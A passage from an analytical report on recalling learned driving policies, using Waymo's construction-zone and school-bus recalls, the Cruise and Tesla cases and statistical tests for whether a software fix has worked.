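Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is one per 356,000, but this rate is not very comparable to the one in 540 for GM's wheels. ODI usually divides complaints by the number of vehicles produced, which makes sense for wheels because every truck uses them on every trip. But some owners of equipped Teslas rarely or never switch FSD on, and even keen users seldom drive straight into low sun. The right unit of exposure would be hours of FSD use in poor visibility, which probably only Tesla can estimate.

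The number of crashes is uncertain too. Electrek reports that NHTSA found signs that Tesla may be under-reporting them. Under-reporting is a general problem with driver-assistance systems, because some carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars and reports 95, while the other relies on its customers and reports 20. The second would look almost five times as safe. For this reason, NHTSA warns against treating the reports as a representative sample.

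The reports also contain little information about cause. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three new deadly crashes from the federal files and how redactions limit what the public can learn from them. In these files, "engaged" includes cases in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds before the crash, or tried to switch it on but the car did not allow it. The label is useful for finding crashes to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the software was steering or that it made a mistake.

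Driver assistance can also come from a company that did not build the car. Owners can add openpilot, made by comma.ai, to many ordinary models. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot in September after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. comma.ai must file crash reports, but if an owner tells only the carmaker about a crash, the carmaker may not know that openpilot was installed.

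### Robots in homes and workplaces, and rules abroad

Warehouse arms and household humanoids are outside NHTSA's authority, but several other reporting rules could apply to them. Not all of those rules were in force in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Information that a product may have a hazardous defect | Yes |
| US workplace safety rules | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Yes |
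| EU General Product Safety Regulation | An accident with a consumer product that causes death or serious harm | Yes, since December 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A machine that its maker believes presents a risk | From January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for safety functions in machinery | A serious incident | August 2027 at the earliest |
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | A safety-critical event on the road | Yes, but not in the US |

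For a home robot sold in the US, the maker, importer and retailer must each report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a possible hazardous defect. Customers can complain on the commission's website, which in 2015 accepted up to 25 photos or documents per complaint, while NHTSA's accepted none. This system depends heavily on the company recognising that it has a defect, and there are no quarterly counts that anyone could use to check its judgement.

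In a US warehouse or factory, the employer must report a worker's death within eight hours and certain serious injuries within 24 hours, but does not have to say which software release the robot was running. If a robot maker has 50 customers and each has one accident, no employer sees a pattern. The maker or the regulator could see one only if somebody records the robot's model and release. A mobile robot that often swings its arm across an empty aisle triggers no report until it kills or seriously injures a worker.

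The EU's new machinery rules will require an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The older Machinery Directive, which applies until January, has no special provisions for machine learning. The AI Act will add duties to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties beyond August 2027.

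For road vehicles, rules in Europe and in other countries that apply UN regulations do more to make manufacturers monitor their systems after approval. UN Regulation 171 requires makers of driver-assistance systems to monitor their performance in use and report to the authority that approved them. The EU's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles also include in-service reporting. National delegates were due to vote in June 2026 on a broader UN regulation for automated driving, which contains similar duties. If passed then, it would take effect in about January 2027 at the earliest. UN regulations of this kind do not bind the US, where Waymo and Tesla run their robotaxis.

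## Recalling a policy and checking the remedy

Once a US maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA and must then carry out a recall. The maker files a public report, defines which units are affected, notifies owners and provides a free remedy, which doesn't have to involve returning the product to a factory. Congress designed these duties for companies that had sold their cars to the public. But Waymo owns every car it recalls and can update all of them wirelessly, which changes each part of the process.

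### Report, population, remedy and notice

In the report, the maker describes the defect, the risk and the events that led to its decision. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the company's first freeway recall, 26E035, on June 8, 2026, and Waymo reported it on June 12. The E stands for equipment, because Waymo recalls its driving system rather than the cars that carry it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, lists the affected component as self-driving software. Manufacturers' early-warning reports have no such category.

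Carmakers usually identify affected cars by build date and part number. Waymo can look up the software on each car, but the recall form still has fields for production dates. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which concerns collisions with gates and chains, "production" ended on November 7, 2024, when Waymo released the corrected software. In the freeway recall, it ended on May 19, 2026, when Waymo restricted freeway driving, although the new software was still four weeks away. An operator can therefore end an affected vintage just by changing where its robots may go.

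The maker has to repair or replace the product, or refund the owner, without charge. In ordinary recalls, many owners never bring their cars in. Waymo can update every car, or keep a car off the road until it has the update. NHTSA's letter still specifies that the update will be "free of charge", even though Waymo is both the maker and the owner.

Owners of a recalled vehicle normally get a letter within 60 days. Waymo had no owners to notify, so it sent no letters. But the people most at risk from a robotaxi in a closed lane are road workers, and the law doesn't require a maker to notify them or the passengers.

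The maker also has to send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones. These mainly track how many units have received the remedy. In a fleet like Waymo's, all of them can have it within weeks. An operator that deploys a release every 30 days will deploy about 60 over the five years of reporting, but the reports don't have to show whether the failure has come back.

### Recalls filed after the repair

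A company that can update its fleet quickly may finish the repair before it decides on a recall. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo that cited collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. NHTSA soon sent the company a list of seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates. It began deploying the decisive release on November 7, 2024, and the whole fleet had it by December 26. Meanwhile, Waymo told NHTSA about nine more collisions. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16.

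Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on May 1, 2025, four months after the last of the 1,212 cars had received the update. Waymo wrote that it issued the recall to meet its reporting obligations. The five-day deadline did not prevent this delay, because it starts only when the company itself decides there is a defect. Waymo and NHTSA spent part of that time discussing how to evaluate the comparative risk of self-driving cars.

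Waymo was clearly right to repair the cars before the recall paperwork was ready, since waiting would have risked more collisions with gates. However, outsiders could examine the remedy only afterward, and Waymo gave them little information. It said the new release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gave no rates. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, in the middle of the rollout, and Waymo did not say which release that car was running.

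Waymo did the same in November 2026 with a recall over police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. Waymo completed the update on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19.

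To obey a hand signal, a car has to remember it after losing sight of the person who gave it. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, which complicates the task. Only one collision is known, so an operator can't verify a fix by waiting to see whether another happens. It would have to stage the situation, for example by driving a van between the car and an actor playing the officer. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a mistake would put an upper bound of one in 100 on the failure rate in that situation.

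### Patch, retrain, roll back, restrict or withdraw

An operator can remedy a defect in a learned policy in several ways. A patch changes the hand-written code or settings around the policy, for example by making the validation layer reject any path that passes between two cones. Retraining changes the policy's weights. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | What it covers | Main side effects |
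|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Days to weeks | Failures that a simple rule can recognise | Needless braking when the rule is wrong |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Situations like the new training examples, and perhaps others | Behaviour may change anywhere |
| Return to an older release | Hours to days, if the operator has kept it ready | Only defects that the older release lacks | Old faults come back |
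| Narrower operating domain | Hours to days | Every failure in the excluded conditions | Lost service, and no evidence on whether the software has improved |
| Withdrawal from service | Hours | Every failure of the policy | Customers use alternatives that may be more dangerous |

Returning to an older release is attractive because it already has an operating record. This remedy suits a defect introduced by a single update, as the school-bus problem was. It would probably not have helped with the gates, since cars had been hitting them for almost two years. It can also bring back a defect from an earlier recall. If Waymo had found a new fault in July 2026 and returned to its software from May, it would have restored the construction-zone defect.

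Narrowing the operating domain works only if the operator can tell when a robot is about to leave it. This is easy for freeways, which are mapped, and harder for floods or temporary roadworks. Operators can also combine restrictions with slower remedies. Waymo, for example, kept its cars off freeways while it prepared new software.

These remedies are less certain if customers own the robots. A warehouse may allow updates only between shifts, and a household robot may be offline for months. The maker then needs to notify owners, much as in a traditional recall, and should expect some robots to keep running the defective release.

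### Two freeway recalls in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The dates below come mainly from its recall filings. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) covers the return of public rides in July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. |
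| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars deal with closures. |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 cars. |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the final remedy. Freeway driving begins to resume on June 25. |
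| July 29 | Public freeway rides return, first in Phoenix. |
| October 1 to November 6 | Waymo records eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. |
| November 9 | Three more incidents follow. |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| By November 18 | Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide. |
| November 19 | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars, without a final remedy. |

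The final remedy for the first recall was therefore in place before the autumn incidents. Waymo confirmed in an amended filing of July 2, published by NHTSA, that every car capable of driverless operation had received the remedy by June 29. NHTSA's letter of June 17 still described it as under development, although Waymo had started installing it the day before.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car down if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned construction and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The filing does not specify how much of this was retraining and how much was hand-written rules.

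The remedy may have helped even though new incidents occurred. It may have worked for some types of closure and missed others, a later release may have undone part of it, or the cars may have encountered more closed lanes. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which release each car was running and how many closed lanes the fleet encountered each month, but Waymo has published neither.

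The incident counts in the two recall filings are weak evidence about whether the remedy worked. The first filing lists 13 incidents in 38 days, and the second lists 11 in 40 days, which is only slightly lower. However, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the 13 incidents happened on only three dates, so they may well have had only a few separate causes.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded, without waiting for a better comparison, that incursions were recurring despite Waymo's corrective actions. The department pointed to three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and one that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates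 these events to November 5 and 6. The Burlingame incursions therefore happened during the period of the first eight incidents in Waymo's filing, before the three on November 9.

The department imposed the ban by changing Waymo's state permit, which it can do without a federal defect case. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The department has set no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so it can gather some evidence while driverless trips are suspended.

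### How the Cruise and Tesla recalls ended

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operation everywhere.

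In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after such a crash. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even if the rate was one in 10 million, showing that the update had reduced the risk would have taken 30 million miles without such a collision, several times the distance Cruise had ever driven without a driver. Cruise later put some cars back on the road with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 before driverless service had resumed, so the update was never properly tested.

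The case also shows how much a recall depends on honest reporting. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. NHTSA had been investigating crashes in which drivers were not paying enough attention, including collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Tesla sent out an over-the-air software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers.

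In April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had crashed, with about 20 crashes reported by May. Nobody could tell from that number whether the update had helped without knowing how many hours people had driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA also had a design concern that didn't depend on crash data, which was that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily switch it off. The query was still open more than a year later.

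### How many clean miles show that a fix worked

Suppose a fleet had 12 failures of one kind in the 10 million miles before a fix. If the fix changed nothing, the expected number of failures in the next x million miles is 1.2x. As in the rule of three, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% when the expected number reaches ln 20, or about 3:

x = ln 20 / 1.2 ≈ 2.5

After 2.5 million miles without a failure, the operator can therefore reject "no change" in the failure rate at the 95% level. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4 million miles, because at the old rate there would be a 5% chance of one or fewer failures over that distance.

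Rejecting "no change" is a weak result. A fix that only halved the failure rate would have a 22% chance of passing the 2.5-million-mile test. Stronger claims take more miles:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles without a failure |
|---|---|
| The failure rate has fallen | 2.5 million |
| It has fallen by at least half | 5 million |
| It has fallen by at least 90% | 25 million |
| It has fallen by at least 99% | 250 million |

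The calculation also assumes the old rate is known exactly. Allowing for the uncertainty in a count of 12 raises the first requirement from 2.5 to 2.8 million miles.

A bigger problem is that operators tend to start a recall after an unusually bad period. If the long-run rate was 8 failures per 10 million miles and the observed rate of 12 was bad luck, the chance of driving 2.5 million miles without a failure, even with no fix, is 14% instead of 5%. Estimating the old rate from a longer record is safer.

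Clustered failures can raise the requirement much further. If failures come in groups of four, as when several cars meet the same roadworks, 12 failures count as only three independent events. The operator then needs about 10 million miles without a failure.

The miles also have to include the situation in which the robots used to fail. For example, Waymo's miles on city streets don't test its remedy for closed freeway lanes.

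Waymo's gate recall could have included a rough check of this kind. The company told NHTSA of nine collisions between late February and mid-December 2024. At that rate, it would have expected about four in the 126 days between the end of the rollout and its decision to recall. The chance of none would have been about 2%, so having no collisions in that period would have been fairly good evidence that the update had worked. Waymo listed no collisions from those months but did not state that there had been none.

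A policy keeps changing after it passes such a test, so engineers should keep charting the failure under later releases. No rule requires it, but the quarterly recall reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of failures and the number of relevant encounters for each release since the remedy.

### Failures caused by the fix

The operator also has to check for new failures. By the rule of three, 2.5 million miles without a failure, which is just enough to confirm the fix, only limits the rate of any new type of failure to 1.2 per million miles. That was the rate of the original failure, so the operator can't rule out a new one that is equally common.

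Engineers can do better by asking what a particular fix is likely to break. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow down on an open freeway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this happens once in 10,000 freeway miles and that one in 100 of these slowdowns leads to a rear-end collision. The fix would then cause one collision per million miles while preventing at most 1.2 entries into closed lanes, most of which would have hurt nobody.

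In 2.5 million miles, the operator would expect only two or three of these collisions but about 250 false slowdowns. That is enough to measure the slowdown rate well, so counting false slowdowns would give an early warning. The change in priorities needs its own check, because a car that gives construction zones more weight gives other hazards relatively less. Engineers could rerun scenarios with debris or a stopped vehicle beside a line of cones and see whether the car still avoids the debris or vehicle.

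A staged rollout can show whether other kinds of failure increase under the new release. This takes time, so the operator has to decide how long to leave the defective release on the remaining robots. If the operator can keep the robots out of the dangerous situation in the meantime, as on the freeways, it has less reason to hurry.

### Should a routine update count as a recall?

When Tesla recalled its FSD software in February 2023, Elon Musk said it was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" to call an over-the-air update a "recall". The complaint has some merit, because people associate recalls with taking a car to a garage. Hogan points out that Waymo's cars could stay in service because the remedy was a software update, although in November they also had to stay off the freeways.

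A more serious objection is that recalls could give companies bad incentives. Almost every release of a learned policy corrects some mistakes, and if each correction led to a recall and a bad headline, a company might describe its fixes vaguely or look less hard for faults. Comparing companies by their number of recalls would also penalise the one that finds and reports its mistakes most diligently. And if NHTSA published a notice for every small improvement, readers could easily miss the important notices.

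A recall creates duties that an ordinary update does not. The company has to describe the failure, record when it learned of it and identify the affected units, and NHTSA can later ask whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA opened such a query into Waymo's school-bus fix in November 2026, because most of the violations had come after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Recall filings are also one of the few public sources on failures without a crash. The filing on construction zones gives the dates and circumstances of 13 incidents, each of which had to appear in a crash report only if it led to a crash.

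Changing the name to something like "safety update" would answer Musk's complaint without removing any of these duties, but it wouldn't settle which updates they should apply to. Legally, they apply when an update corrects a safety defect, however easy the repair. An update that stops cars from driving into construction zones probably qualifies, but one that makes lane changes smoother doesn't.

In the cases in between, the company usually decides first, and it has an interest in calling a defect an area for improvement. A regulator such as NHTSA could check these decisions by asking for a sample of release notes and the failures that prompted each change. It would then see some of the fixes that the company had decided not to call recalls.

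## A full case: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on a two-lane road without a median. The bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side to warn them. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped buses more often. Outsiders can follow this case unusually closely because school districts and two federal agencies kept their own records.

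| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release that brings out the problem |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly. |
| September 22 | First known event with this cause |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rising rate of bus passings and find the cause. |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens investigation PE25013. |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides on a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. |
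| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet. |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 into the remedy. |

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA describes a conflict between two reasonable aims. A car should stay where it is while a school bus has its stop arm out. It should also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The failure happened in four steps:

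1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. From these predictions, it calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The feature for priority vehicles had long been in the software and caused no known failures of this kind until the August release changed how the software made predictions. A test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed the problem, because a wrong prediction about a bus did harm only through a different part of the system. The hotfix gave staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of its way.

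The time of year may also have hidden the problem. Cars driving in July meet few school buses, and Austin's schools opened on August 19, the day before the release date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of the fleet ran the new software for its first four weeks, met 300 stopped buses a week and failed at 5 in every 10,000 of them. The expected number of failures would be 0.6, with a 55% chance of seeing none before the wider deployment.

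### What each observer saw

| Observer | What it recorded in autumn 2025 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's field monitoring | The event of September 22, then a rising rate | Unknown, since Waymo has not published its counts |
| The press | One video from Atlanta | Everything that nobody filmed |
| Citations | 12 that Waymo linked to this cause, from September 25 to November 14 | Passings that no camera or officer saw |
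| Austin's bus cameras | 19 violations from August 19 to November 14 | Every other city, and the cause of each violation |

Waymo's monitoring found the September 22 event without relying on a citation. The engineers' analysis of "increased rates" in October is one of the clearest public signs that a robot operator tracks the rate of a specific failure. Waymo has not described its baseline or what counted as an alarm. It decided on the hotfix about six weeks after the broad deployment. A CUSUM chart designed to detect an increase from 0.5 to 1.5 failures a week takes about seven weeks on average to do so. Waymo's response was therefore fairly quick if the increase was about that size, but it could have been faster if the increase was much larger.

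Michigan Public (2025) reported that in September, WXIA-TV in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The car had come from the side, stopped, then driven around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists this media report as the only basis for opening the federal investigation, PE25013, with no complaints from the public and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA still considered earlier incidents highly likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

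NHTSA dates the Atlanta incident to September 22, the same day as Waymo's first known event. They were probably separate incidents. Waymo says the car in the first known event slowed to 5 mph and that its own monitoring found the event. It gave a different explanation for Atlanta, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

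Austin's school district had the most systematic outside record of these violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing buses since the first week of school, weeks before the first event that Waymo attributes to the August release. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to that release. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, so some may also predate the release.

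The videos also show more than one kind of failure. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, some cars stopped and then drove around the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation. Others did not stop at all, or passed the first of the bus's two stop arms before stopping beside it. Waymo's explanation is unlikely to account for the cars that never stopped.

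Violations are counted late even with a camera on every bus. On November 20, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) notified Waymo of three violations that the district had learned of in the previous two days. The latest of the 19 had happened on November 14. The district also complained that five violations had happened after Waymo's November 5 letter about software updates. These five are weak evidence against the hotfix, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and nobody outside the company knows which release each car was running.

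### The remote assistant's "No"

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, reconstructed what happened next from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

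1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus.
4. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out. Another car followed it.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been unclear, or the assistant may have made a mistake.

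This was a different failure from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, then drove on because of a person's answer, so this could have happened even if the November hotfix worked perfectly. Preventing it requires a different remedy, such as requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus or keeping the car stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended arm.

Remote assistants' errors need their own unit of exposure, the number of questions cars ask them about bus signals. As an invented example, suppose cars ask such a question at 2% of stopped buses and assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 200 questions. Those errors would cause one illegal passing per 10,000 stopped buses, even if the driving software never made a mistake. Waymo could measure the assistants' error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work.

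### Most incidents came after the fix

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said the hotfix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo declined Austin's request to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Ekbatani quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that two or three more violations followed.

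A test of that length could not have measured the rate of a rare failure. If each trial took three minutes, two cars could complete about 160 trials. If they failed at 7 in 10,000 stops, and the staged stops were no harder than real ones, the chance of seeing any failure would be only about one in ten. The test could still have helped check whether the cars recognised the lights on different makes of bus.

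On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it identified during PE25013 happened after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the hotfix.

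That is clear evidence that the cars kept passing buses, but it does not show whether they did so more or less often than before. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. The fleet also grew, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met in either period.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 afterwards. Before the fix, they met 3,000 stopped buses a week. The table gives two possibilities for the period afterwards. In one, the count ends in mid-January and the fleet stays the same size. In the other, the count runs until November and a larger fleet meets 5,000 buses a week.

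| Hypothetical period | School weeks | Buses met | Illegal passings | Per 10,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 9 | 27,000 | 20 | 7.4 |
| After, count ends in January | 6 | 18,000 | 30 | 16.7 |
| After, count ends in November | 36 | 180,000 | 30 | 1.7 |

In both cases, 60% of the incidents come after the fix. But the failure rate more than doubles if the count ends in January, and falls by more than three-quarters if it ends in November. If the fix had changed nothing, about 43 of the 50 incidents in the longer period would have come after it, so seeing only 30 would be good evidence of an improvement.

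NHTSA has not published the dates of the incidents it counted. It had asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If the count includes those, the period before the fix is much longer than nine weeks, and a majority of incidents after the fix looks worse for Waymo. The count also depends on NHTSA's definition, which covered every passing regardless of cause, even if the bus was only starting to extend its stop arm. Schools, journalists and two federal agencies may also have searched more thoroughly for incidents after the fix than anyone had before it.

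### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the query by saying it had made "significant improvements" and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes this statement and notes that Waymo is its only source. The article also reports that NHTSA's query lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

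Austin's public figures allow a rough check because the district's cameras were in place before the fix. The school-week counts below are estimates that leave out holidays.

| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| November 17 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Mid-January to March | At least 1 | 10 | At least 0.1 |
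| April to early November | No citations, according to Waymo | 20 | 0 |

The five violations after the fix are the 24 that Ekbatani reports for mid-January minus the 19 known in November. At the old rate, about eight would be expected in five and a half weeks, and the chance of five or fewer would be about one in six. Austin's count in mid-January therefore could not show whether the hotfix had helped. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that a later incident, on March 25, became part of the NTSB investigation.

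Waymo's clean record since March would be much stronger evidence. By the rule of three, 20 school weeks without a citation limit the rate in Austin to about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. This assumes that Waymo's statement is complete, that the cameras worked as before and that the cars still met as many buses. The record is also little evidence that the November hotfix caused the improvement, because later changes to the software or to remote assistance could have caused it.

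Citations undercount incidents, since even the first known event of September 22 did not lead to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents. Waymo's cars may have behaved well there, or the district may have had no good way of detecting violations. State laws differ on whether drivers must stop on four-lane roads, so the same behaviour can bring a ticket in one state and not in another.

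Comparing Waymo's citations with those of human drivers requires the same missing number. Austin mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to drivers of all kinds in the autumn of 2025, and Waymo had 19 violations, or about one for every 350 citations. Whether that is better or worse than average depends on Waymo's share of the cars that met stopped buses.

### A chart by release and cause

To settle whether the remedy worked, Waymo or NHTSA would need a chart of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, with a separate record for each release and cause. It would require:

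- the number of stopped buses with active signals that cars on each release met;
- every illegal passing, including those without a citation;
- the release that the car was running, especially during the changeover in November;
- the cause of each passing, assigned under the same rules before and after the fix.

NHTSA requested most of this on December 3, 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the causes, the time of any request for remote help and how Waymo had learned of the incident. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, but a single total per car is not enough to compare software releases because each car had run several.

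Waymo's answers about how it learned of each incident could also help estimate how many incidents it missed, because they would show what share of Austin's 19 violations its own monitoring had already found. The best public figure for exposure is much vaguer than the count NHTSA asked for. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but he didn't say how many of those buses had stopped.

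With complete records, the chart might have looked like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Release | Stopped buses met | Car moved to clear the way | Car missed the signals | Wrong remote answer | All causes, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 27,000 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 7.0 |
| November hotfix | 80,000 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Later releases | 60,000 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |

The hotfix removed the failure it was meant to fix, even though 24 of the 43 incidents here, again a majority, came after it. Cars on the hotfix miss the signals at the same rate as cars on the August release, about 1.5 times per 10,000 buses, so that problem needs a separate fix. Wrong remote answers seem to have become more common, but there was only one before the hotfix, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

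The records could just as well show the opposite. If cars on the November release had moved to clear the way at 40 of the 80,000 buses, they would have been failing at nearly the old rate, and the remedy for the recalled defect would clearly have been inadequate. NHTSA's count of incidents before and after November 17 isn't enough to tell these two results apart.

Waymo may have had enough data to tell whether the fix had worked before it filed the recall. If the August release caused 14 of these failures in 27,000 encounters, about 5,800 encounters without another would be enough to reject "no change" at the 95% level. At 3,000 encounters a week, that takes about two school weeks, and about two and a half passed between the end of the rollout and December 10. The same test would have given no information about a remote assistant's mistake in January.
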